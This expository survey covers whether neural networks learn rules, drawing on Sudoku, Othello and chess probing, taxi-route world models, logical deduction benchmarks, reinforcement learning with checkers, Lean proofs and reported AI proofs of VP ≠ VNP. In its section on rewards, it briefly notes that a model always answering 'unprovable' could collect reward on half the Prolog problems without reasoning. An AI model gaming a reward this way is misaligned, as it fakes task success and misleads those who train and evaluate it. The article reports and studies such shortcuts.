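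Larger grids are a stricter test. A 16×16 Sudoku follows the same rule with 16 symbols and 4×4 boxes, so a person who can solve the small version knows how to play the large one. Most of the networks in this section can't take such a grid as input. Drozdova's network has vectors for nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and it produces nine numbers per cell. McDonald and Bartlett encode each cell in four bits, which would be enough for 16 symbols, but their network accepts only nine rows of 36 bits. They trained a new model for each size of grid. Jolicoeur-Martineau's best Sudoku network has separate weights for each of the 81 positions.

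*Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a recursive network without these limits. It treats all symbols alike by construction, so renaming the digits in a puzzle renames them in the answer in the same way. This design replaces the augmentation otherwise needed to teach renaming, and it lets the network accept symbols absent from training. After training only on 9×9 grids, the network generalized to 4×4, 16×16 and 25×25 grids. As with the network for logical formulas of any size, part of that transfer comes from the design.

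## Othello moves and taxi routes as tests of what the model represents

A network that obeys a rule may contain something like the rule, or it may contain many shortcuts that usually give the same result. The parity experiments could not show which, because a stored list of valid patterns would have produced the same images. Researchers have therefore looked inside networks and designed tests of behaviour that shortcuts should fail. Much of this work uses the board game Othello and taxi routes through Manhattan. In both cases the training data list only moves, so the network never receives the board or the map that determines which moves are legal.

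### Legal moves learned from move lists

Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 Othello board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. For example, if four adjacent squares in a row are empty, white, white and black, Black may play on the empty square and turn both white discs black. A disc can change colour many times, so the legal moves depend on the whole game so far.

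In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, with an arbitrary symbol for each square. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. For a second network, trained on about 112,000 championship games, the rate was 5.17%.

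Memorized games cannot explain the low error rate. Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on games with that opening was still only 0.02%. However, different openings can lead to the same board, so some of the test positions may have appeared in training.

### Reading the board from the activations

A network's activations are the numbers its layers compute on the way to a prediction. Li and colleagues trained probes, which are small separate networks, to predict from these numbers whether each square on the board was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on as few as 1.7%, compared with about 25% when they used activations from an untrained network, so most of the information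 came from training.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a probe with a hidden layer may have computed the board itself instead of reading it from the model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this doubt by labelling each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent, instead of black or white. A linear probe then got 99.6% of squares right, compared with 75% using the black and white labels.

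A linear probe cannot reliably recover a disc's colour from whose turn it is and whether the disc is "mine" or "yours", because no weighted sum of those two facts gives the colour. The players normally alternate, so a disc is black if it is "mine" on one of Black's turns or "yours" on one of White's. The probe can still find the empty squares, and because about half the squares are full on average, it scores about 75% if it guesses the colour of the discs. The larger probe probably combined turn and ownership itself, but the network already represented who owned each disc.

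Even a very high probe score needs a baseline, because part of the board can be worked out directly from the move list. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared the linear probe with a baseline that ignores colour changes, and found that the probe achieved 92% of the possible improvement over it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy from language models of several designs, so the result does not depend on one network. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) found that the probes for different squares and colours share a common structure, which makes it less likely that the network has 64 unrelated detectors, one for each square.

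### Changing the board inside the network

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test for use, Li and colleagues changed the activations $x$ until the probe reported a different board $B'$, in which one disc had the opposite colour. They did this by repeated small steps,

$$x' = x-\alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x),B')}{\partial x},$$

where $p(x)$ is the probe's output, $\mathcal{L}$ measures its distance from $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They began midway through the network and repeated the edit at each later layer. If $B'$ had eight legal moves, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the wrong and missing ones.

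When scored against the changed board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edit also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network computes legal moves from a representation of the board, because a list of remembered positions would not include impossible ones.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at each layer. Adding the vector for "empty" erased a disc, with an average of 0.02 errors. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained one transformer on several versions of the game with different rules. The versions shared much of their board representation, and a probe trained on one version could be used to edit the board in another.

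### Many local rules

These edits do not show how the network works out the board or gets from the board to the legal moves. It may combine many small rules, each covering a few squares and usually right. One reason to expect this is that the network has too few layers to replay the game one move at a time, as a person would. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about one layer per move to do so, and this one has eight layers for up to 60 moves.

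*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one such rule from earlier research. If A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, a certain neuron shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours". It does this regardless of who owned the discs on B4 and C4, so it must sometimes be wrong, and the rest of the network has to outweigh it.

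Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that reaches its prediction after at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In one of the later layers, the trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons well ($R^2$ above 0.7). The researchers then switched off the neurons associated with one pattern that makes a given move legal. Outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons therefore do what the trees describe, but other parts of the network usually compensate when they are switched off.

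A collection of local rules could fully determine which moves are legal from a given board position. A move is legal if the line from its square in some direction has one or more opposing discs followed by one of the player's own. The 60 playable squares have 960 such patterns, fewer than the neurons in one layer. A network with a detector for each pattern would follow the legality rule exactly, but it would not transfer to a 10×10 board because that board has its own patterns.

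The case for shortcuts is stronger in the second half of the game, where Nanda and colleagues found that the network often had the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. It may use a simpler test at that stage, since most of the board is full and an empty square is more likely to be legal. Yet editing the network's internal board late in the game still changed its predictions, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network seems to use both the board and shortcuts. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) allows for this combination and treats such a board as a world model that only partly explains the network's behaviour. Singh and colleagues also cite a mechanism that carries changes of ownership from one move to the next, which does not fit the local-rule account.

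*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) found that a network trained on Sudoku represents the puzzle by the groups that the rules constrain (rows, columns and boxes), whereas Othello networks represent the board square by square.

### Chess against a hostile opponent

A low error rate on ordinary games is weak evidence of a low error rate on unusual ones. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested 24 chess models by having a program play White against them. On each turn, the program chose the legal move after which the model gave the most probability to an illegal reply. Every model made at least one illegal reply.

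One model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 17% of games when it also chose White's moves, in 67% when White moved at random, and in 97% against the adversarial program. A model's measured validity therefore depends heavily on how the test positions are chosen. A single illegal move proves that the model does not follow the rule everywhere, but a long search that found none would not prove that it does.

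Another program chose moves that would make the board probe as wrong as possible. It caused illegal replies in 54% of games, fewer than random moves did. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models, the board the probe finds has no causal role in the prediction. But their probes read the last layer, where the network may no longer need the board. The Othello edits began midway through the network, so both results may be right.

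### Two tests from automata theory

Some tests of whether a model has learned the whole rule don't require access to its activations. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives such tests from the theory of finite automata. A finite automaton is a list of states, with the moves each state allows and the state each move leads to. Programmers can also use one to control which words a language model may write. The Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that for any two states of the smallest possible automaton, there is some sequence of moves that one state allows and the other does not.

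For example, suppose a piece moves left (L) or right (R) along a line of four positions, starting at position 1. It cannot move left from position 1 or right from position 4. Positions 2 and 3 both allow L and R as the next move, so checking single moves cannot tell them apart, but checking sequences of two moves can. RR is allowed from position 2 but not from position 3, because the first R already takes the piece to position 4.

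The table compares the true rule with two faulty models. One always allows both moves. The other allows three moves to the right in total, regardless of any moves to the left.

| Sequences so far | Positions reached | When RR is legal | Model that allows every move | Model that allows three rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R and RRL | 2 and 2 | After both | After both | After R only |
| R and RR | 2 and 3 | After R only | After both | After R only |

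After all three sequences, both models give the correct set of next moves. The top row tests what Vafa and colleagues call sequence compression, which requires two sequences that reach the same state to allow the same continuations. The bottom row tests sequence distinction, which requires sequences that reach different states to differ in the continuations they allow. The model that allows every move passes only the compression test, and the model that counts rights passes only the distinction test.

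The weakness of single-move tests is clearer on long lines. On a line of 1,000 positions, a model that picks left or right at random, with no information about where the piece is, would make a legal choice 99.95% of the time during a long random walk, because the piece is rarely at an end.

To score distinction, let $B(q_1,q_2)$ contain the shortest continuations that state $q_1$ allows and $q_2$ does not. Let $A_m(s)$ contain the continuations that the model allows after sequence $s$. If $s_1$ leads to $q_1$ and $s_2$ to $q_2$, the recall is

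$$\frac{\left|B(q_1,q_2)\cap\left(A_m(s_1)\setminus A_m(s_2)\right)\right|}{\left|B(q_1,q_2)\right|},$$

the share of real differences that the model also makes. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. Language models give every move some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a move as allowed if its probability is above 1%. They estimate the scores from samples, since there are too many continuations to check them all.

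### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on taxi routes. The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way connections. Each training example contained an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "N" or "SW". The researchers trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks. In the detour test, they replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones and checked whether the rest of the route was still valid.

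| | Shortest routes | Altered street lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turn | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Intersection found by a linear probe | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |
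| Valid routes, 10% detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time, but replacing one turn in a hundred made almost a third of its routes invalid. The random-walk network was far less affected, probably because its training routes were already indirect, but it still failed the compression test for half of the states. When Vafa and colleagues tested only single next moves, the same network scored 100% on compression. Looking only at single next moves also makes positions 2 and 3 in the toy example look identical.

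The 1% threshold puts the two networks trained on efficient routes at a disadvantage. They should give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so the test counts that turn as forbidden. Part of their low score therefore reflects their training data. The detour test is less affected because it requires only a valid continuation, though it puts these networks in situations that almost never appeared in their training routes.

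Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's routes. They sampled 6,400 origins and destinations and added a false street only when a route could not fit the real ones. The resulting maps had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. As a control, they drew maps from valid routes with random errors added at the same rate. The random-walk network's map was much further from the real one than its control was, so the network's errors were not random. However, the method draws every error as a street, so the drawing does not show that the network contains such a map.

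Li and colleagues' Othello network trained on random games did better on the same tests. It scored 0.98 for compression, and 0.99 and 1.00 for the precision and recall of distinction. It also continued to play legally after detours. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, and with 10% random detours only 5% of its games were valid. In both domains, models learned the rules better from random moves than from expert ones.

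### The map inside the taxi network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the activations of the random-walk taxi network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. In 200 test cases, they also edited the represented position to place the taxi at an intersection next to its destination. The network then chose the correct last turn 93% of the time, compared with 8% after a random edit. On intersections held out from its training, a probe of the activations was right 89.2% of the time about where each legal turn would lead.

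Beckmann and colleagues attribute the invalid routes to errors in how the network tracks its position. The network represents some 4,500 intersections as overlapping directions in a few hundred dimensions. When the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for another intersection can exceed it, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the true one. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations, so most of these mix-ups don't lead to an illegal turn.

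The map-drawing test exposes the harmful errors. Its destinations were typically 32 turns away, compared with 9 in training. In the researchers' own runs, more than half of the illegal turns occurred when the taxi had already made at least 60 turns and was still at least 20 turns from its destination. Only 0.1% of training positions met both conditions. Even a small chance of error at each turn also adds up over a long route, as it does over the cells of a Sudoku grid.

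The compression test has a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection. The network had the right position at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures arose later, as the routes continued. A low compression score therefore shows that the network treats two equivalent routes differently, but not that it had the wrong position at the end of either one.

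This explanation covers only part of the failure. The researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position after every turn, which required supplying the true position. The share of routes without illegal turns then rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but the compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, still far from 1.

The defence also does not apply to the networks trained on efficient routes. In the shortest-route network, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections. The 91% in the table is an average over test positions, so results may still be poor at less common intersections. Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that this network had not recovered the street map still looks right.

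Changing the training objective can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next move. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison of two small random-walk networks, the added objective raised the accuracy of the street probe from 81.9% to 94.8%.

### Learning a new task from a few examples

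A network that represents the board should also learn new tasks about the board easily. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) by giving each board a random label of 0 or 1 and training a network further on a small sample of labelled games. They repeated this with many sets of labels. If the network generalizes from the board, it should give the same label to two games that reach the same board, and should not consistently give the same label to games that reach different boards.

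A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for separating different boards, where 1 is perfect. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore did not make the network more likely to generalize from the board.

The trained networks tended to group boards that had the same legal next moves. When the researchers trained one of them to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves. This fits the training loss, which directly measures only next-move prediction. Grouping boards this way would also explain why the networks predicted single moves well but did poorly on longer continuations, since two boards that allow the same moves now can allow different ones later.

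A transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Vafa and colleagues then trained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They got a different meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when the model received the true masses, positions and velocities.

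These results are consistent with the successful Othello edits. Activations that contain the board also contain other information, such as the order of the moves, and a network trained on a new task can use that instead. A probe for the board alone would not reveal this. The networks in the 2025 study were also less accurate, with about 90% of their top predictions legal, compared with 99.99% for Li and colleagues' network. The test has practical value, because the networks that scored better on it also did better on new tasks that depended on the board, such as predicting which colour had more discs.

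## Logical deduction in language models and machine-checked proofs

Deduction means working out what follows from given facts and rules. An Othello network has to discover one fixed set of rules, but in deduction problems the input includes different rules each time, so the network has to learn how to apply rules in general. In 2022, researchers showed that a network could score almost perfectly on such problems without having learned to do so. By late 2026, language models were proving famous conjectures, with a program checking every step.

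### The SimpleLogic problems

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, created a class of very easy deduction problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem lists facts and rules about a person named Alice and asks whether she has a certain property. The properties are adjectives picked at random, so their meanings don't help. This example comes from the paper, without the dozens of rules that the shortest proof doesn't need:

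- **Facts:** Alice is shiny. Alice is tender. Alice is lonely.
- **Rules:** If lonely, then tame. If tame, then friendly. If friendly, then dull.
- **Question:** Is Alice dull?

Forward chaining, a standard method, starts from the facts and keeps adding whatever the rules allow. The first round adds "tame", the second "friendly" and the third "dull", so the answer is "true" and the problem has depth 3. The answer "false" means only that the facts and rules don't prove the property. To confirm this, a solver has to keep applying the rules until they add nothing new.

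The network in the study was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT can represent a correct solver by choosing its parameters by hand. The first layer sorts the text into conditions and conclusions, and later layers each carry out one round of forward chaining. In each round, every condition of a rule gets a value of at least 0.8 if it is already established and at most 0.2 if not. A rule has up to three conditions, and dummy conditions that are always true fill any empty places. If $s$ is the sum of the three values, the layer computes

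$$10\,\big[\max(0,\,s-2.3)-\max(0,\,s-2.4)\big].$$

When all three conditions hold, $s$ is at least 2.4 and the result is 1, so the conclusion becomes true. When one is missing, $s$ is at most 2.2 and the result is 0. The 12-layer BERT built this way solved every problem up to depth 10.

### High accuracy without the general method

Zhang and colleagues then trained BERT on examples with depths from 0 to 6, which they generated in two ways. One method draws the facts and rules, then computes the answer. The other decides which properties are true, then draws facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but each produces some kinds of problem more often than the other does.

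| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Both | 99.9% | 99.8% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Both | Answers first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

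Forward chaining works equally well on all these problems, so a network that had learned it would not fail when the method of generating them changed. Training on both kinds of data did not fix this failure, since a small change to one of the methods lowered accuracy at depth 6 to 55.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

BERT was a classifier here, not a generator. It read the whole problem and gave a one-word answer in a single pass, without writing intermediate steps. The result concerns small models of that time and provides little direct evidence about later models that reason in writing.

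### Why the number of rules gives away the answer

Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so the answer tends to be "true" more often in problems with more rules. In the rules-first data, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues call a clue like the number of rules a statistical feature. Its correlation with the answer follows from logic itself, so it appears in almost any natural collection of deduction problems.

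Zhang and colleagues removed this clue for problems with up to 80 rules by discarding examples until "true" and "false" were equally common at each number of rules. A network trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on answers-first problems of depth 6, compared with 57.3% for the original network. The original network's accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.5% on ordinary rules-first problems to 88.3% on balanced ones, which they attribute entirely to rule counting. Part of the drop may be because the balanced problems are harder, since even the network trained on balanced data did 2.6 points worse on them. Rule counting can't explain most of the failure on answers-first problems, because the network trained on balanced data still scored only 68.1%.

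Other clues include the number of facts and the average length of the rules. Removing several at once quickly becomes impractical. If a share $p$ of the problems with some combination of features have the answer "true", and $p$ is above one half, balancing them means keeping all the "false" ones and an equal number of "true" ones. That leaves a share $2(1-p)$ of the problems, so the researchers would have to generate

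$$k=\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many. Among problems with 15 facts, $p$ was 90.8% and $k$ about 5.5. Restricting these to a narrow range of average rule lengths raised $k$ to 20, and restricting them further to exactly 58 rules raised it to 55.6. There are countless such combinations, and nobody can list them all.

This argument shows that clean data are out of reach, but it doesn't show that a network has to rely on the clues. The clues almost never settle an answer completely, so a correct solver would have a lower training loss than a network that uses them. But training may not lead to that solver. In *Symbolic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), Van den Broeck, one of the researchers, previewed a further result in which a network that started with the correct hand-built parameters un-learned the method during training. If so, training can fail to keep the correct solution as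 well as fail to find it. He also argued that larger networks would not help, because accuracy on the training distribution was already near 99% and left little to improve.

### Deeper deduction in newer models

Models released since then can apply relations to unfamiliar names. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 11 open models, with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters, on relations such as family ties and age. Each prompt stated two relations among three people or things and asked about a third that followed from them. The larger models were reliable in most settings, including with new names. *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (Cao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on abstract symbolic problems also carried over to realistic tasks in ordinary language.

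In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) tested longer inferences, with depths up to 22. They used Prolog, a programming language made of facts and rules, with arbitrary symbols so that knowledge of the world would not help. Half the queries were provable, and they made the other half unprovable by changing one necessary fact.

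All eight models did well on shallow problems, but beyond depth 10 most scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The best, GPT-5.5, was still accurate at depth 16 but fell to 67% at depth 20. An ordinary Prolog program solved even the largest problems in half a second. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so accuracy may now stay high at greater depths.

Deeper problems were also longer, from 133 tokens at depth 0 to about 62,000 at depth 22. *QMFOL* (2026) identifies this as a common weakness of deduction tests, which rarely vary depth alone. To separate depth from length, Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran a second test on four open models, asking questions of different depths about the same programs, which were about 2,600 tokens long. Accuracy was 86% when the models only had to look up a fact and 68% at depth 10. With short programs, they had looked up facts correctly 99%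 of the time. Both length and depth therefore made the task harder.

The researchers conclude that the models have not learned a robust general method for such proofs. The output limit, 64,000 tokens for most models, may explain some failures on the deepest problems, because those proofs use every rule and copying each rule once would take nearly all the available tokens. The limit explains less of the decline at depth 10, where the programs were much shorter and only some models ran out of tokens.

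The models' written reasoning is further evidence that they did not learn a general method. Many models answered "unprovable" more often as depth increased, whether or not the query was provable. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 queries unprovable but identified the missing fact in only 34 of its summaries, so, like BERT, it could give the right answer for the wrong reason.

### Symbol-like mechanisms inside networks

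Some networks contain mechanisms that resemble rules over variables. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied the open model Llama3-70B on patterns of three words. In an ABA pattern, the third word repeats the first, so after "sun lamp sun" and "fork tree fork", the correct way to continue "chair rain" is "chair". In an ABB pattern, the third word repeats the second. Marcus and colleagues used similar patterns in 1999 to study rule learning in seven-month-old infants.

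The model answered 95% of these problems correctly, although the words were random. Yang and colleagues traced the answers to three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text:

1. Heads in the early layers compare the words in each example and mark the third word as an A or a B.
2. Heads in the middle layers use these marks to predict whether the next word should be an A or a B.
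3. Heads in the late layers find the word that has this role in the unfinished example.

The researchers tested whether the model uses these marks by building pairs of prompts with the same third word, which was an A in one prompt and a B in the other. Copying the heads' activations between paired prompts shifted the answer toward the other rule. When the researchers switched off the heads with the strongest effect, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off other heads in the same layers had no such effect until almost all were off.

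The marks still contained some information about the particular words, so the mechanism is only approximately symbolic. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. The task also requires far less reasoning than a long proof.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on the same patterns to find out when such mechanisms develop. They measured the average activation $\hat e_A$ at the third word in ABA examples and $\hat e_B$ in ABB examples. They then replaced the activation $z$ at that word in an ABA prompt with

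$$z-\hat e_A+\hat e_B,$$

and did the reverse for ABB prompts. The flip rate is how often this makes the network follow the other rule. It was near 0% after training on 200 examples and 100% after training on 100,000.

In another experiment, the researchers gave some words a fixed role in training, so that a word might appear only as an A. When every word had a fixed role, accuracy on similar test problems stayed near its maximum, but the flip rate fell from 98% to near 0%. Networks trained this way with a small vocabulary failed when the researchers reversed the roles, much as BERT had failed when the way of generating problems changed. Networks with larger vocabularies passed the reversed test. Flip rates were also higher with more kinds of rule, and with much longer training when the vocabulary was small. The mechanism also developed in simpler networks without attention.

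Varied data can thus make a general method easier to learn than shortcuts, even if some clues remain. But BERT had trained on hundreds of thousands of varied problems, and these patterns take only one step to complete, so variety may not be enough for longer deductions.

### Rewards for correct answers

Developers now also train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and the program gives a reward $r(y)$ of 1 if the text $y$ ends in the correct answer and 0 if not. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used this kind of reinforcement learning for its R1 model. Training raises the average reward by following the gradient

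$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[r(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big].$$

Training with a proof checker raises the log-probability of a text, as imitating data does, but the model writes the text instead of taking it from a training set. The checker's result determines whether training makes that text more likely. The model can therefore learn from a successful line of reasoning that nobody wrote down for it. The checker adds information about the rule that the ordinary training loss doesn't contain, so this method combines learning with a written rule.

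Reinforcement learning requires the model to succeed sometimes. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 independent attempts have only about a 15% chance of including a correct one. When answers are easy to guess, a model can also earn rewards without reasoning correctly. A model that always answered "unprovable" would earn a reward on half of the Prolog problems. A program that checks every step of the reasoning avoids this problem, and mathematicians already have such programs.

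### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. As *ProofBridge* (2025) explains, Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if lonely, then tame" is a function that turns any proof of "lonely" into a proof of "tame". Let $f$ be the fact that Alice is lonely, and let $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ be the three rules in the SimpleLogic example. The proof that Alice is dull is then

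$$h_3(h_2(h_1(f))).$$

The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks this from the inside out. Rule $h_1$ requires a proof of "lonely", and $f$ is one, so $h_1(f)$ proves "tame", which $h_2$ requires, and so on. If someone left out $h_2$ and wrote $h_3(h_1(f))$, the kernel would reject it, because $h_3$ requires a proof of "friendly" and $h_1(f)$ is a proof of "tame". The number of other rules doesn't affect the result. Anyone who relies on the proof has to trust the kernel, but not the person or model that wrote the proof.

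A language model can use Lean in several ways. In the simplest, it writes the whole proof without constraints and then submits it for checking. The model can still write invalid steps, but Lean's kernel rejects them, and the model can try again.

A language model can also search for a proof inside Lean, one command, or "tactic", at a time. If the goal is to prove "dull", a tactic that applies the rule "if friendly, then dull" changes the goal to "friendly". Lean carries out each tactic and immediately returns the new goal, or an error if the tactic doesn't apply. The model can then return to an earlier goal and try something else.

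The strictest method allows the model to choose only from legal steps. Van den Broeck describes a similar method for ordinary text, which gives a word zero probability if adding it would make a required condition impossible to meet. In a proof, legal steps can still reach a dead end. In the full SimpleLogic example, the rules lead backward from "friendly" to "proud" to "glamorous", but proving "glamorous" requires "plain", which no fact or rule supplies. In general, no program can rule out all such dead ends in advance, because no algorithm can decide for every mathematical statement whether a proof exists.

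### What Lean does not check

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but that statement may not be the one people intended. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers this a bigger concern than bugs in Lean. If someone copied a SimpleLogic rule incorrectly, Lean could verify a valid proof for the wrong problem. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers translated into Lean by AI, therefore advises people to compare the formal statements with the originals. Its proofs contain no "sorry", a command that makes Lean accept a step without proof.

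A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof that comes with it. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a user gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof of a true statement and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT returned a correct Lean proof that used a different argument.

These limits matter more now that AI produces many proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) counts 722 mathematics papers in OpenAI's release of October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. The post describes Lean as an important sign of correctness but recommends testing AI-written code first, and notes that Lean itself has had a bug that affected its reliability.

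Proof-checking software can also certify a proof before anyone understands it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The proof came with a Lean certificate, but Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

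### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. It is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast method of solution. The central example compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a 2×2 table with rows $a,b$ and $c,d$, they are

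$$\text{determinant}=ad-bc,\qquad \text{permanent}=ad+bc.$$

For larger tables, both add up many products, but the determinant has some minus signs where the permanent has only plus signs. The determinant is easy to compute. Valiant conjectured that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the table's size $n$. Lance Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the number of steps that Anthropic's proof shows to be necessary. For some constant $c>0$ and large $n$, it is at least

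$$2^{c(\log_2 n)^{4/3}}=n^{\,c(\log_2 n)^{1/3}}.$$

The exponent of $n$ on the right keeps growing, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of $n$. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI's bound, which has 5/4 in place of 4/3, is slightly weaker but enough for the same conclusion. He writes that the Lean versions certify the proofs well beyond what journals normally require.

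张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that an internal version of Anthropic's Claude found a proof that VP ≠ VNP, wrote the paper and translated the proof into Lean. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's Lean version has about 73,000 lines.

These proofs are strong evidence that language models can do more than reproduce familiar deductions. No proof of the conjecture was known, so the model couldn't have copied one from its training data. Clues such as the number of rules may suggest whether a statement is true, but they aren't enough to produce a proof that the kernel accepts. The kernel also doesn't choose the lemmas or the overall strategy. Random search would be hopeless at this scale, so the model must have learned which steps were worth trying.

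A finished proof doesn't show how often the model made mistakes while writing it. Even rare errors add up over 73,000 lines, as they do over the cells of a Sudoku grid. With a checker, the model can find and repair errors one at a time, and a verified lemma stays verified however many steps follow. This may help explain how AI could produce such long proofs in the same year that GPT-5.5 lost track of chains of about 20 steps, although the systems that proved VP ≠ VNP were also newer and more capable.

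## Handwritten digit sums, with logic as a training signal

A proof checker can only accept or reject a proof, so a model that learns from its results has to produce some accepted proofs before it can improve. A rule gives more guidance if the training procedure computes the probability that the network's outputs satisfy the rule. That probability changes smoothly with the network's parameters, so training can raise it gradually.

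Researchers often use handwritten digits to demonstrate how logic can serve as a training signal. Each training example is a pair of images whose only label is the sum of the two digits, such as a 1 and a 2 with the label 3. The developer supplies the rule of addition, and the network has to learn to read the digits.

### From a sum to two digits

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, combined a small network with ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts have probabilities. The network turns an image into ten probabilities, one for each digit. If $p_i$ is the probability that the first image shows digit $i$, and $q_j$ the probability that the second shows $j$, then

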